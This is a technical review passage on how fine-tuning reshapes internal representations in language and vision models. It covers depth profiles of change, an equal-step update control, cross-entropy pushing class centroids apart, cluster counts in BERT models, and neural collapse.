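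ALBERT helps test whether later layers change most because their weights receive larger updates, although Phang and colleagues did not design it as a test of this. All of ALBERT's layers share a single set of weights, so fine-tuning changes every layer's weights by the same amount. The representations in late layers still changed far more than those in early layers.

Accumulation remains possible in ALBERT because changes in early layers carry over into later ones. It doesn't require larger updates or task-specific late layers. If each layer added a change of the same size in an unrelated direction, the total change after 12 layers would be $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, times the change after one.

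### Billa's 240 runs

Billa made the most systematic attempt to separate these explanations, with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of roughly 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the data came from nine smaller models: three encoders from the BERT family, four decoders (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and CodeGen), and two non-transformers (Mamba and RWKV). The other six were larger versions of OPT and Pythia, used to check whether the results held at larger sizes.

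The models were trained on Wikipedia sentences with up to five objectives. Two were the usual pretraining objectives, masked language modelling (MLM, filling in hidden words) and causal language modelling (CausalLM, predicting the next token). A third hid whole spans of text. The other two, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, train the sentence vectors themselves. SimCSE pulls together two slightly different vectors for the same sentence and pushes away those of other sentences. BERT was also trained on next-sentence prediction.

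For each run, Billa recorded the vectors for 290 probe inputs before and after training, at 10, 25, 40, 60, 75, 90 and 100 per cent of the network's depth. The vectors were averages over all the tokens in an input. A straight line fitted to the seven Procrustes distances gives the slope of the profile:

$$\Delta(d) = \alpha d + \beta$$

Here $d$ is the depth from 0 to 1, and a positive slope $\alpha$ means that change tends to increase towards the output. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 standard runs, and the exception was a CodeGen run with a slope of −0.03. CKA gave the same sign every time. The slopes were also positive in the larger OPT and Pythia models, and for CausalLM they hardly varied with model size.

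The 190 runs cover 38 pairs of model and objective, each under five training conditions, so they are not 190 independent tests. One condition froze the bottom half of the layers, and another gave earlier layers progressively lower learning rates, so both favoured larger changes in the later layers. The runs in which every layer had the same learning rate are better evidence, and their slopes were still positive.

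A positive slope also doesn't guarantee that the last layer changed most. When Pythia-160m trained on SimCSE, the distance was 0.13 near the input, about 1.17 through the middle of the network and 0.57 at the output. The fitted line has a steep slope of 0.418 because the distance near the input is so low.

The slope varied with the objective, much as the depth of change varied between tasks in BERT. Billa estimated how far each objective was from pretraining by comparing the gradients that the objective and pretraining produced at the last layer before any fine-tuning. In eight of the nine smaller models, more distant objectives tended to have steeper slopes, although each comparison used only four or five objectives. The steepest slope in BERT-base, about 1.09, came from next-sentence prediction. BERT's existing output head labelled 88 per cent of the sentence pairs as consecutive when only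 half were, so training began with a large, consistent error.

### Making every layer take equal steps

To test the role of update size, Billa added a control called equal-step. After each AdamW step, the program rescales the update in every layer $\ell$ so that

$$\frac{\|\Delta W_\ell\|}{\|W_\ell\|} = 0.001$$

where $\|W_\ell\|$ is the overall size of the layer's weights and $\|\Delta W_\ell\|$ is the size of the update. If a layer's weights have a norm of 50, every step moves them by exactly 0.05, in the direction AdamW chose. If larger updates alone made the later layers change more, the slope should disappear. Billa applied the control to five of the smaller models, with four objectives each. These five cases show the range of outcomes:

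| Model | Block type | Objective | Standard slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | MLM | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | CausalLM | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | SimCSE | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | CausalLM | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | CausalLM | 0.272 | 0.160 |

BERT kept 90 per cent of its slope on MLM, and OPT's slope became steeper. Billa concludes that in such cases the profile reflects more than update size. The full profiles suggest that update size still explains a good part of the concentration, even in these cases. In the standard BERT run, the distance rose from 0.066 near the input to 0.330 at the output, a factor of five. With equal steps it rose from 0.292 to 0.512, a factor of less than two. The slope barely changed because it measures the difference between the ends of the network,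 but the late layers lost most of their relative lead. In OPT the factor fell from about 40 to 4.

The slopes near zero also need careful interpretation. Pythia's profile on CausalLM peaked at 0.96 in the middle of the network and fell symmetrically on both sides, so a line fitted to it has no slope even though the layers changed by different amounts. In GPT-2, SimCSE changed the final layer about as much under equal-step as in the standard run, with distances of 1.13 and 1.12, but the distance at the layer nearest the input rose from 0.10 to 1.07, close to the maximum of 1.41. Billa attributes this to SimCSE sending almost no gradient to the early layers of decoders. The control scales up whatever those layers receive to full size, so they make large and mostly random movements.

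Equal-step also increased the total amount of change, although Billa chose the ratio of 0.001 to keep the total comparable. In the BERT run on MLM, the seven distances add up to 2.65, compared with 1.21 in the standard run, even though the standard run lasted three times as long. Part of the difference in shape could come from this larger total change.

Even when every layer's weights change by the same amount, the effects accumulate with depth because the last layer receives the altered outputs of all the earlier ones. If representations still change more in later layers under this control, that shows late layers can change more without larger weight updates, but it doesn't show that they hold task-specific features.

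### Sequential and parallel blocks

The equal-step results partly followed the design of the layers. In a sequential block, as in BERT, OPT and GPT-2, the attention part adds its output to the residual stream, and the feed-forward part then reads the updated stream. In a parallel block, as in Pythia and CodeGen, both parts read the same vector and the layer adds their outputs together, so the feed-forward part can't use attention's output until the next layer.

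The sequential models kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 cases, and both exceptions were SimCSE runs. The parallel models clearly kept one in only 2 of 8, both CodeGen runs on language modelling. Billa suggests that sequential blocks specialise by depth, while parallel blocks do so only when the training signal differs between depths, but presents this as an interpretation, not a demonstrated mechanism. The study could hardly demonstrate a mechanism with only two parallel models, which also differ from the others in their training data.

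The pattern did not hold in larger models. Billa repeated the CausalLM test on OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B, with the same number of steps and the same effective batch size. OPT's equal-step slope fell from 0.296 to 0.099, and Pythia's rose from zero to 0.265. Billa describes this as a narrowing. The gap did shrink, from 0.296 to 0.166, but it also reversed, with Pythia, the parallel model, now having the larger slope. One run per model is too few to establish a trend, but it does show that the block type doesn't determine the outcome.

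### The share of the last layer

How much of the change occurs in the final layer depends more on the model than on the objective. Billa added up the CKA change at the seven depths and found that the final layer accounted for 42 per cent of the total in BERT-base and 99 per cent in GPT-2. OPT's share was as high as GPT-2's, while Pythia's (47 per cent) and CodeGen's (56 per cent) were closer to BERT's.

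Part of this contrast comes from the choice of CKA, which is barely sensitive to changes outside the dominant directions. In GPT-2's CausalLM run, the CKA change at 90 per cent depth was only 0.001, but the Procrustes distance was 0.147. Measured by Procrustes distance, the final layer accounts for 62 per cent of the change in that run and 27 per cent in BERT's MLM run. GPT-2's change is still far more concentrated in the final layer than BERT's, but its middle layers change more than the 99 per cent figure suggests.

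### Large changes and important layers

A layer can change a lot during fine-tuning without mattering much to the task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four decoders, the largest of them Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The representations changed most in about the last tenth of the layers. To find the parts that the fine-tuned models relied on, they estimated, for each internal connection, how much the output would suffer if that connection carried the signal from a corrupted input, such as a review with its emotional words masked. The 400 most important connections preserved at least 90 per cent of performance. These connections clustered in a few layers, which were often not the ones that had changed most.

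The method measures importance in the fine-tuned model, so a component that pretraining already equipped for the task can be essential without changing at all. Li and colleagues also base their claim of a weak relationship between importance and change mainly on changes in attention patterns, and they don't report a correlation.

Restricting training to certain layers is a more direct test. Zhao and colleagues divided OLMo2 models into fifths and placed LoRA weights in some of them, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly constant. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OLMo2-7B did best when only a single intermediate fifth was trained, scoring 37.5 per cent compared with 28 per cent for LoRA in every layer. OLMo2-1B scored 13.5 per cent when only the top fifth was trained, compared with 19 per cent for LoRA in every layer. Billa also found no general advantage in training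 only the layers that had changed most. Mamba usually did better with this choice than with randomly chosen layers, but BERT did worse on two of three objectives. LoRA in all layers beat both choices in most cases.

### Limits of the depth profiles

Billa's study has a single author, and most of its models have 350 million parameters or fewer. The equal-step control only covers models up to 1.4 billion parameters, and the runs on larger models used LoRA. The study did not test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and all its training text came from Wikipedia. The probe inputs were mathematical and relational statements, although BERT's objectives ranked in the same order when tested on 290 Wikipedia sentences.

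The probe inputs also had no class labels. The slopes measure how much the arrangement of all the points changed at each depth, so they can't distinguish two classes moving apart from two classes merging. Zhou and Srikumar used labels in their study of BERT and found that examples with different labels moved apart while the points largely kept their original layout.

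## How training on labels moves class centroids apart

Training on labels normally uses the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Take a hidden representation $h$ with correct label $y$, and a classification head with one vector $w_k$ for each label $k$. The logits are $w_k \cdot h$, and the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -\,w_y\cdot h + \log \sum_k e^{w_k\cdot h}$$

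Gradient descent lowers the loss by taking small steps in the direction in which it falls fastest. To find that direction for $h$, differentiate $L$ with respect to $h$ and reverse the sign. The first term gives $w_y$. The second gives minus the mean of all the head vectors, each weighted by its current probability. With step size $\eta$, the representation moves to

$$h + \eta\Big(w_y - \sum_k p_k w_k\Big)$$

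In *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) split this step into a pull of strength $1-p_y$ towards the vector of the correct label and a push of strength $p_k$ away from the vector of every other label. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the correct label and 0.35 and 0.05 to two others. The pull then has strength 0.40 and the pushes 0.35 and 0.05, so most of the push is away from the more probable of the two wrong labels.

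A two-class example shows how this separates centroids. Let $w_A = (1, 0)$ and $w_B = (-1, 0)$. Every point of class A lies at 0.5 on the first axis and every point of class B at −0.5, with any values on the second axis. All the points are already on the correct side. For a point of A, the logits are 0.5 and −0.5, which give probabilities of about 0.731 and 0.269. With a step size of 1, the point moves by

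$$(1,0) - 0.731\,(1,0) - 0.269\,(-1,0) = (0.538,\ 0)$$

The points of B move equally far the other way, and the distance between the centroids along the first axis grows from 1.00 to about 2.08. The next step is smaller because the model is now more confident:

| Steps | Probability of the correct label | Gap on the first axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88.9% | 2.08 |
| 2 | 92.6% | 2.52 |
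| 10 | 97.9% | 3.82 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 6.01 |

The push weakens as confidence rises but never reaches zero, because softmax never gives a label a probability of exactly 1. Both head vectors are zero on the second axis, so the points don't move along it and keep any structure they had in that direction.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved a closely related result in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for the reverse of this example, where the points stay still and the classifier's weights move. If a flat surface can separate the classes, no finite set of weights minimizes the loss. The weights grow without limit under gradient descent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Fine-tuning usually lasts a few passes through the data, so it stops long before this unlimited growth matters.

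Zhou and Srikumar were surprised that fine-tuning BERT moved the labels apart, because in most of their tests a flat boundary could already separate them beforehand. The model didn't need wider gaps to get those examples right, but cross-entropy also rewards confidence in the correct label, which wider gaps increase. Cross-entropy makes wider gaps likely but doesn't require them, because longer head vectors can also increase confidence. If both head vectors in the example doubled in length, the probability of the correct label would rise from 73.1 to 88.1 per cent without any point moving.

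### Moving points through shared weights

The example treats each representation as a free point, which Yang and colleagues describe as a simplification. A real network computes its representations from weights that all inputs share, and training can move a point only by changing those weights. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, worked out what follows for $N$ training examples. Write $g_n$ for the step that example $n$ would take as a free point, which is $w_y - \sum_k p_k w_k$ for its own label and probabilities. When the head is a single matrix, example $j$ moves by approximately

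$$\Delta h_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{n} K_{jn}\, g_n$$

The matrix $K_{jn}$ measures how far a weight change made for example $n$ also moves example $j$. If the network below the head were a single matrix multiplication, $K_{jn}$ would be the dot product of the two inputs, so examples with similar inputs would move together. If an example of class A had an input similar to those of many class B examples, the weight changes made for those examples would push it too. In a deep network, $K_{jn}$ can also change the direction of the push. Training can therefore affect the second axis too, and a point the model already classifies with near certainty can still move because of weight changes made for other examples.

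The head also affects how the representations move. A new head starts with random vectors, so the first pushes go in arbitrary directions. They are also large, because the model initially gives the correct label no more probability than chance. Ren and colleagues trained the head alone before fine-tuning the whole network, and the longer they did so, the less the representations moved afterwards. They also prove that the average movement is at most a constant times the average initial error in the probabilities, though they call this bound loose. In one of their tests, which fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the STL10 image dataset, validation accuracy was highest when they stopped training the head before it had converged.

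They also took a small network pretrained on handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on distorted ones, using seven different lengths of head training. After fine-tuning, they saved each head separately from the rest of its network and tried every combination of the two. Heads from other runs worked badly on the representations that had changed most, and much better on those that had changed mildly. Yet scatter plots of the mild and strong cases looked alike. Two fine-tuned models can separate the same classes equally clearly and still arrange them differently.

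### Cluster counts in five sizes of BERT

Zhou and Srikumar tested five English BERT models, from BERT-tiny, with 2 layers and 4.4 million parameters, to BERT-base, with 12 layers and 110 million. They left out BERT-large because its results varied too much between fine-tuning runs. They fine-tuned each model separately on five tasks:

- POS: the part of speech of a word, with 17 labels.
- DEP: the grammatical relation between two words.
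- PS-role and PS-fxn: two labels for the meaning of a preposition. In "she works at a bank", "at" literally marks a place, which is its function, but it relates an employee to an employer, which is its role.
- TREC-50: the type of a question, with 50 labels.

BERT-base trained for three passes through the data and the smaller models for ten. Afterwards Zhou and Srikumar froze the representations, trained new two-layer classifiers on them and compared their accuracy with that of the same kind of classifier on the original representations. They also ran DirectProbe, which returns one cluster per label if flat surfaces can separate the labels. The last layer of BERT-tiny changed most in this respect:

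| Task | Clusters before | Clusters after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 3,936 | 20 | 90.76 | 91.67 |
| DEP | 653 | 46 | 86.74 | 89.04 |
| PS-fxn | 402 | 40 | 74.14 | 74.40 |
| PS-role | 46 | 46 | 58.38 | 60.31 |
| TREC-50 | 399 | 51 | 68.12 | 84.04 |

On DEP and PS-fxn, fine-tuning reduced hundreds of clusters to exactly one per label. It left three more clusters than labels on POS and one more on TREC-50. No model reached one cluster per label on TREC-50, where fine-tuning reduced the number of clusters from between 110 and 399 to 51 or 52.

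The change in cluster count doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy improves. On POS, BERT-tiny lost more than 99 per cent of its clusters, but its accuracy rose by less than one point. On PS-role, the count stayed the same and accuracy rose by two points. One reason is that the clusters come from training examples and the accuracy from test examples. Another is that every stray point that blocks a merger raises DirectProbe's count, but a two-layer classifier can draw curved boundaries around many of these points.

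### Wider gaps in the last layer

Where each label already had a single cluster, fine-tuning couldn't reduce the number of clusters any further, but it changed the distances between them. In the paper that introduced DirectProbe, Zhou and Srikumar measured the smallest distance between any two labels in the last layer of BERT-base. One of the tasks, semantic relation, is to identify how two nouns in a sentence relate to each other.

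| Task | Smallest gap before | Smallest gap after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 0.778 | 4.231 | 77.51 | 81.62 |
| Preposition function | 0.333 | 2.686 | 86.13 | 88.40 |
| Part of speech | 0.301 | 0.770 | 93.59 | 95.95 |
| Semantic relation | 0.421 | 4.734 | 86.85 | 90.03 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.345 | 1.075 | 91.52 | 94.82 |

Gaps and accuracy rose on all five tasks, though not in proportion. The gap grew elevenfold for semantic relations and threefold for grammatical relations, but accuracy rose by just over three points in both cases.

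The smallest gap involves only one pair of labels, so other pairs could have moved closer while it grew. In the later study, Zhou and Srikumar therefore tracked the distance from each label to its nearest neighbour throughout fine-tuning. In the last layer of BERT-base, this distance was larger after fine-tuning than before for every label on all four tasks where they could measure it. They excluded TREC-50 because its labels never became fully separable. The increase wasn't always steady, as the distance for one PS-role label, STUFF, fell during part of training.

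They also drew the paths of three POS centroids that started close together. In layer 12 the three moved in different directions. Centroids in the early layers mostly move together, and in layer 1 these three followed nearly the same path. The movements were also larger in layer 12. Projected onto two dimensions, the displacements of all the POS centroids had values between about −3 and 3 in layer 2, and between about −12 and 13 in layer 12.

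Raw distances also depend on the length of the vectors, so an increase could come from longer vectors alone. *Towards Robust Version Identification in the Wild* (2026) shows that scaling all vectors to the same length can reverse a result, in a model that recognizes versions of the same piece of music. On one dataset, fine-tuning reduced the average distance both within and between classes. The distance within classes shrank proportionally more, so the ratio of between-class to within-class distance rose from 2.78 to 3.23, indicating better separation. After scaling, the ratio instead fell from 3.43 to 3.21, indicating slightly worse separation.

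Two results are evidence that fine-tuning does more than stretch BERT's representation space. First, stretching would move the centroids outwards in straight lines from a common centre and preserve the relative distances between labels, but Zhou and Srikumar observed neither effect. Second, in their cross-task test, training that widened the gaps between one set of labels narrowed the gaps between another.

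### How much of the layout survives

Zhou and Srikumar compared BERT-base before and after fine-tuning and found that the correlation between the two lists of label distances stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers. They call this surprisingly high and conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the relative positions of the labels. A correlation of 0.5 is modest support for that conclusion, because it means the original distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones, so the labels could still have been rearranged a good deal. It does rule out an arbitrary new arrangement, which would give a correlation near zero.

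Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small decoder from Google, on four tasks separately. The cosine between the vectors before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.96 in every layer. This can't show that fine-tuning preserved the layout of the labels, because a large component common to all the vectors can keep the cosine high even if the differences between labels change completely.

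### Training examples and test examples drift apart

The push acts directly only on the training examples. Test examples move because they pass through the same weights, and how closely they follow depends on how much they resemble the training examples. The two sets should therefore become less alike. Zhou and Srikumar correlated the distances between labels in the training set with those in the test set. The correlation fell after fine-tuning in all 16 combinations of model and task where they could measure it both before and after. In BERT-base, it fell from 0.97 to 0.70 on POS and from 0.82 to 0.52 on PS-role.

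Accuracy still rose in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task. The exception was BERT-small on PS-fxn, where it fell from 86.26 to 85.08 per cent. That combination also had the lowest correlation between training and test distances after fine-tuning, 0.44. Zhou and Srikumar conjecture that keeping the training and test sets from diverging might ensure that fine-tuning helps, but they say they can't draw a conclusion from one case.

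That caution is justified because the PS-fxn test set has only 457 examples, and the drop amounts to five or six prepositions. The standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.35 points reflect only variation from retraining the classifier, and a second fine-tuning run of BERT-small might well have shown a gain instead of a loss. The correlation also doesn't track accuracy elsewhere. BERT-base on PS-role had one of the lowest correlations, 0.52, but its accuracy rose by more than six points.

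The test-set distances are unreliable on the two preposition tasks. There are 457 test examples and 40 labels, an average of about eleven examples per label. BERT-small has 512 dimensions, more than the number of test examples, so even random labels would almost certainly be separable. This must account for some of the low correlation.

### When training brings labels together

Fine-tuning that widens the gaps between the labels it trains on may well narrow the gaps between others. Zhou and Srikumar tested this by fine-tuning BERT-base on PS-fxn, PS-role or POS, then measuring the gaps between PS-fxn labels in the last layer of each model. They trained new classifiers for PS-fxn but did not fine-tune the models further.

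| Fine-tuned on | Labels further from nearest neighbour | Labels closer | Average change in distance | PS-fxn accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.75 |
| PS-fxn | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58 |
| PS-role | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| POS | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24 |

Training on PS-role, a related task, moved most of the PS-fxn labels apart but brought 13 of them closer to a neighbour. Training on part-of-speech (POS) tagging brought all 40 labels closer to a neighbour.

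POS tagging gives all prepositions the same label, ADP, so the loss pushes "in", "of" and "at" towards the same head vector whatever they mean. It doesn't reward keeping the meanings of place, time and possession apart. This explains the lack of divergence but not quite the convergence, because in the free-point model a shared push doesn't change the other directions, like the second axis in the example. BERT's final normalization step may cause the convergence. When it stops a vector's length from growing, a larger component in one direction leaves less for the rest. For example, a vector of length 5 might have a component of 3 for part of speech and 4 for meaning. If training raises the first to 4.5 and the length stays at 5, the second falls to about 2.2, and differences in meaning shrink with it. Zhou and Srikumar didn't test this explanation.

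The accuracies follow the same order as the distances, and Zhou and Srikumar take this as confirmation that larger gaps lead to better generalization. Their reasoning is that a wide gap leaves room for many different boundaries, so a classifier is more likely to find one that also works for new examples. They have other evidence that points the same way. Across the 12 layers of the original BERT-base, the smallest gap and the best accuracy rise and fall roughly together. Mistakes also concentrate on labels that lie close together. On preposition function, the closest group of label pairs contained 42 per cent of the pairs but 97 per cent of the errors. (The same comparison says much less about grammatical relations, where that group contained 86 per cent of the pairs to begin with.)

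Three fine-tuned models and a baseline can't establish that greater distance between centroids causes higher accuracy. Four results would fall into a predicted order by chance one time in 24, and the model trained on PS-role got only three or four more test examples right than the model with no fine-tuning. The drop of about twenty examples after POS training is less likely to be chance. A bigger problem is that each condition changed two things at once. Training on PS-role teaches the model something about what prepositions mean, which could raise accuracy and widen the gaps between centroids without either affecting the other. POS training could likewise lower accuracy by removing information about meaning, and narrow the gaps only as a side effect.

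Distance alone also can't be the cause in any simple sense, since lengthening every vector by the same factor moves all the centroids farther apart without changing which decisions a classifier can make. To test the causal claim, researchers would have to change the relative separation of the labels without changing the information in the representations.

### Next-token training on narrow text

Developers also fine-tune decoders by continuing next-token training on one kind of text, such as film reviews or code. The formula for the push is the same, except that unembedding vectors replace the head vectors and the classes are the possible next tokens. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, found in theory and in small experiments that the representations of contexts with the same set of next tokens converge in part of the space. In real text,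 a context usually has more than one possible continuation, and *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) describes how shared continuations link different contexts and arrange their representations by meaning.

Next-token prediction separates representations by a property such as sentiment only to the extent that the property changes the next token. "I loved this" and "I hated this" may both continue with "film", and the loss at that point does not push their representations apart. It does so later, where one review continues with "wonderful" and the other with "dreadful". This push is weaker and less direct than the push from training on sentiment labels.

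The evidence on sentiment is thin. In one informal, unreviewed experiment, a single GPT-2 model was trained on IMDb film reviews with a next-token loss. The distance between the centroids of positive and negative reviews grew in all layers during the first pass through the data, grew further during the second and levelled off in the third. The experiment didn't divide these distances by the within-class spread, and a t-SNE plot of the last layer showed no distinct clusters. Accuracy on 200 test reviews rose from 45.5 to 96.0 per cent, but the training prompts included the sentiment labels, so the model was partly learning the labels. The model also became far worse at predicting neutral text, which suggests that training changed much more than its handling of sentiment.

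The effect extends beyond GPT-2 and sentiment. *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that training BERT, GPT-2, LLaMA-3 and Qwen-3 on dialogue generally made clusters of words such as "um" and "uh-huh" more distinct. The models receive these words as input tokens and predict them, so training acts on them more directly than on the sentiment of a whole review. Narrow training can also move representations without separating classes, if it adds nearly the same vector to every input's representation. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* found a readable bias towards the training topic in activation differences, even on the first few tokens of random text.

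Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, provide stronger evidence on narrow data. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B on 1,000 examples from one of ten datasets, which covered mathematics, code, general instructions and traditional language tasks. They then took the final-layer vector of the last prompt token for nearly 10,000 examples from all ten datasets. For each example, they computed the share of its 300 nearest neighbours that came from the same dataset. The dataset of origin acts as a class here, although they never trained the model to name it.

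Examples from the training dataset and closely related datasets generally moved closer together, while the other datasets became harder to tell apart. After training on MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems, the neighbour share fell for every dataset except MathInstruct itself and OpenMathInstruct. As with the meanings of prepositions after POS training, distinctions that weren't needed for the new data became weaker. However, a lower neighbour share could mean either that the other datasets' centroids moved closer together or that their points spread out and mixed. Harada and colleagues also made this detailed comparison in only one model.

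## How points with the same label gather, and what structure remains

Training on labels usually moves the centroids of different classes apart, but a class can move as a whole without its points drawing together. In the extreme case of clustering, called neural collapse, every class shrinks to its centroid. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found image classifiers approaching this state in their last layer. They trained three standard network designs on seven datasets, with most runs lasting 350 passes through the data. Training continued long into what they call the terminal phase, the period after a network stops making mistakes on the training images.

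### The four parts of neural collapse

We assume $C$ classes, each with the same number of examples. Let $h_{i,c}$ be the last-layer representation of example $i$ in class $c$, $\mu_c$ the centroid of class $c$, and $\mu_G$ the mean of all the points. The classification head has a vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class. Arrows show what each quantity approaches as training continues.

1. The points of each class gather at their centroid, so the within-class covariance, which records spread in every direction, vanishes:
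$$\Sigma_W = \text{average of } (h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top \to 0$$
2. The centroids become equally far from the overall mean and equally spaced in angle. For any two classes $c$ and $c'$:
$$\|\mu_c-\mu_G\| - \|\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\| \to 0, \qquad \cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}$$
3. The head vectors line up with the centroids. If $W$ contains all the head vectors and $M$ all the centred centroids:
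$$\frac{w_c}{\|W\|_F} - \frac{\mu_c-\mu_G}{\|M\|_F} \to 0$$
4. The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest centroid:
$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h+b_c) \to \arg\min_c \|h-\mu_c\|$$

With three classes, the centred centroids form an equilateral triangle. They could be at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), for example. Each has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5, so they point 120 degrees apart. With four classes, the centroids form a regular tetrahedron and the angle is about 109.5 degrees, and with ten classes it is about 96.4 degrees. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame. It is possible only if the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions.

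The angle of 120 degrees is weaker evidence than it looks, because centred centroids always add up to zero, and three vectors of equal length that add up to zero must point 120 degrees apart. Abrahao (2026) proves more generally, in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, that if the centred centroids of $C$ classes have equal lengths, their average cosine is exactly $-1/(C-1)$, whatever the network has learned. For example, four centroids at the corners of a square have cosines of 0 between neighbours and −1 between opposite corners, which average to −1/3, the same as for a regular tetrahedron. With four or more classes, researchers therefore have to check that the individual angles are equal, as Papyan and colleagues did.

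### Why long training favours collapse

The free-point example from the previous section, with head vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), shows part of why points with the same label gather. The push on a point weakens as confidence rises, so points that start behind others in their class catch up. Suppose one point of class A starts at 2 on the first axis and another at 0.5. After 100 steps, the distance between them shrinks from 1.5 to about 0.06.

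Cross-entropy doesn't affect spread along the second axis, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training includes, can remove it. In the simplified model, the penalty also applies to the length of each representation. Points of class A at (3, 2) and (3, −2) have the same loss as a point at (3, 0), but they are farther from the origin, so merging them at (3, 0) reduces the penalty. The same is true of any two distinct points with the same label. Because cross-entropy is a convex function of the representation, the loss at their midpoint is never higher than their average loss, and the midpoint's squared length is always less than the average of theirs. The best solution therefore has a single point for each class.

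The penalty also explains the equal angles. When lengths are limited, the loss depends mainly on the angles between classes, and the closest pair contributes most of it. Suppose three centroids have length 1, and each class's head vector has length 5 and points the same way as its centroid. If the centroids are all 120 degrees apart, the average loss is about 0.0011. Narrowing one angle to 90 degrees and widening the other two to 135 degrees raises the average loss to about 0.0047, because the narrower angle adds more loss than the wider ones remove.

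Real networks can't place each point freely, and training penalizes their weights rather than their representations. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that these differences hardly matter in very deep networks. ResNets and transformers add each layer's output to a running sum, so they can divide one large change into many small ones. If $L$ layers share a change of size $a$, each needs a weight of about $a/L$, and the squared weights add up to only about $a^2/L$. With enough layers, the network can move the points almost anywhere with almost no weight penalty.

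The theorem describes the weights with the lowest possible total of loss and penalty, and training may not find them. It assumes layer normalization, classes of equal size, and identical labels for identical inputs. The optimum approaches collapse only as the depth $L$ grows. Its distance from collapse shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, so halving it takes about four times as many layers. For the standard design, which has two weight matrices in each feed-forward part, the proof also requires the penalty on every layer except the last to weaken as the network gets deeper. Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset on which collapse does not occur without this condition.

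They also trained small networks of 2 to 34 blocks and found that collapse did become stronger with depth, including in transformers that classified film reviews. But each run lasted 5,000 passes through the data, while Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT-base for three passes.

### Whether ordinary fine-tuning reaches collapse

A short fine-tuning run could still cause partial collapse. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that collapse is gradual and that its features begin to appear before the terminal phase of training. Training examples may also collapse when new examples do not, as *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Other researchers have reported collapse on test examples as well, so the question is not settled.

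Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, measured within-class variability directly during fine-tuning. They wanted to know why retraining only the last layer on held-out data can improve accuracy on rare kinds of input, and they suspected that collapse was the reason. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on the ImageNet photographs, to tell waterbirds from landbirds (Waterbirds) and blond from non-blond celebrities (CelebA). They also fine-tuned BERT-base to recognize toxic online comments (CivilComments) and to judge how two sentences relate (MultiNLI, the task called MNLI earlier). Their measure was

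$$\mathrm{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the centroids and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, which ignores every direction in which the centroids don't differ. With two classes, the formula reduces to twice the variance along the line between the centroids, divided by the squared distance between them. If that distance is 4 and the standard deviation along the line is 1, NC1 is 0.125. Spread at right angles to the line doesn't count. A value of zero therefore wouldn't prove that each class had shrunk to a point, but a value well above zero does rule it out.

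On all four datasets, NC1 fell during the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly level. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The values for training and held-out examples were within a factor of ten of each other, whereas collapse confined to the training set should make them differ by much more. Hill and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence of collapse within standard training lengths, and rejected their original explanation of why last-layer retraining helps.

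Hill and colleagues estimated NC1 from random vectors, ten for the image models and three for the text models, because the full matrices would have taken up to 425 gigabytes of memory. When only one or two directions contribute much to NC1, such an estimate can easily be off by half its value. It is therefore too rough to detect small changes, but a fall of several orders of magnitude should still show.

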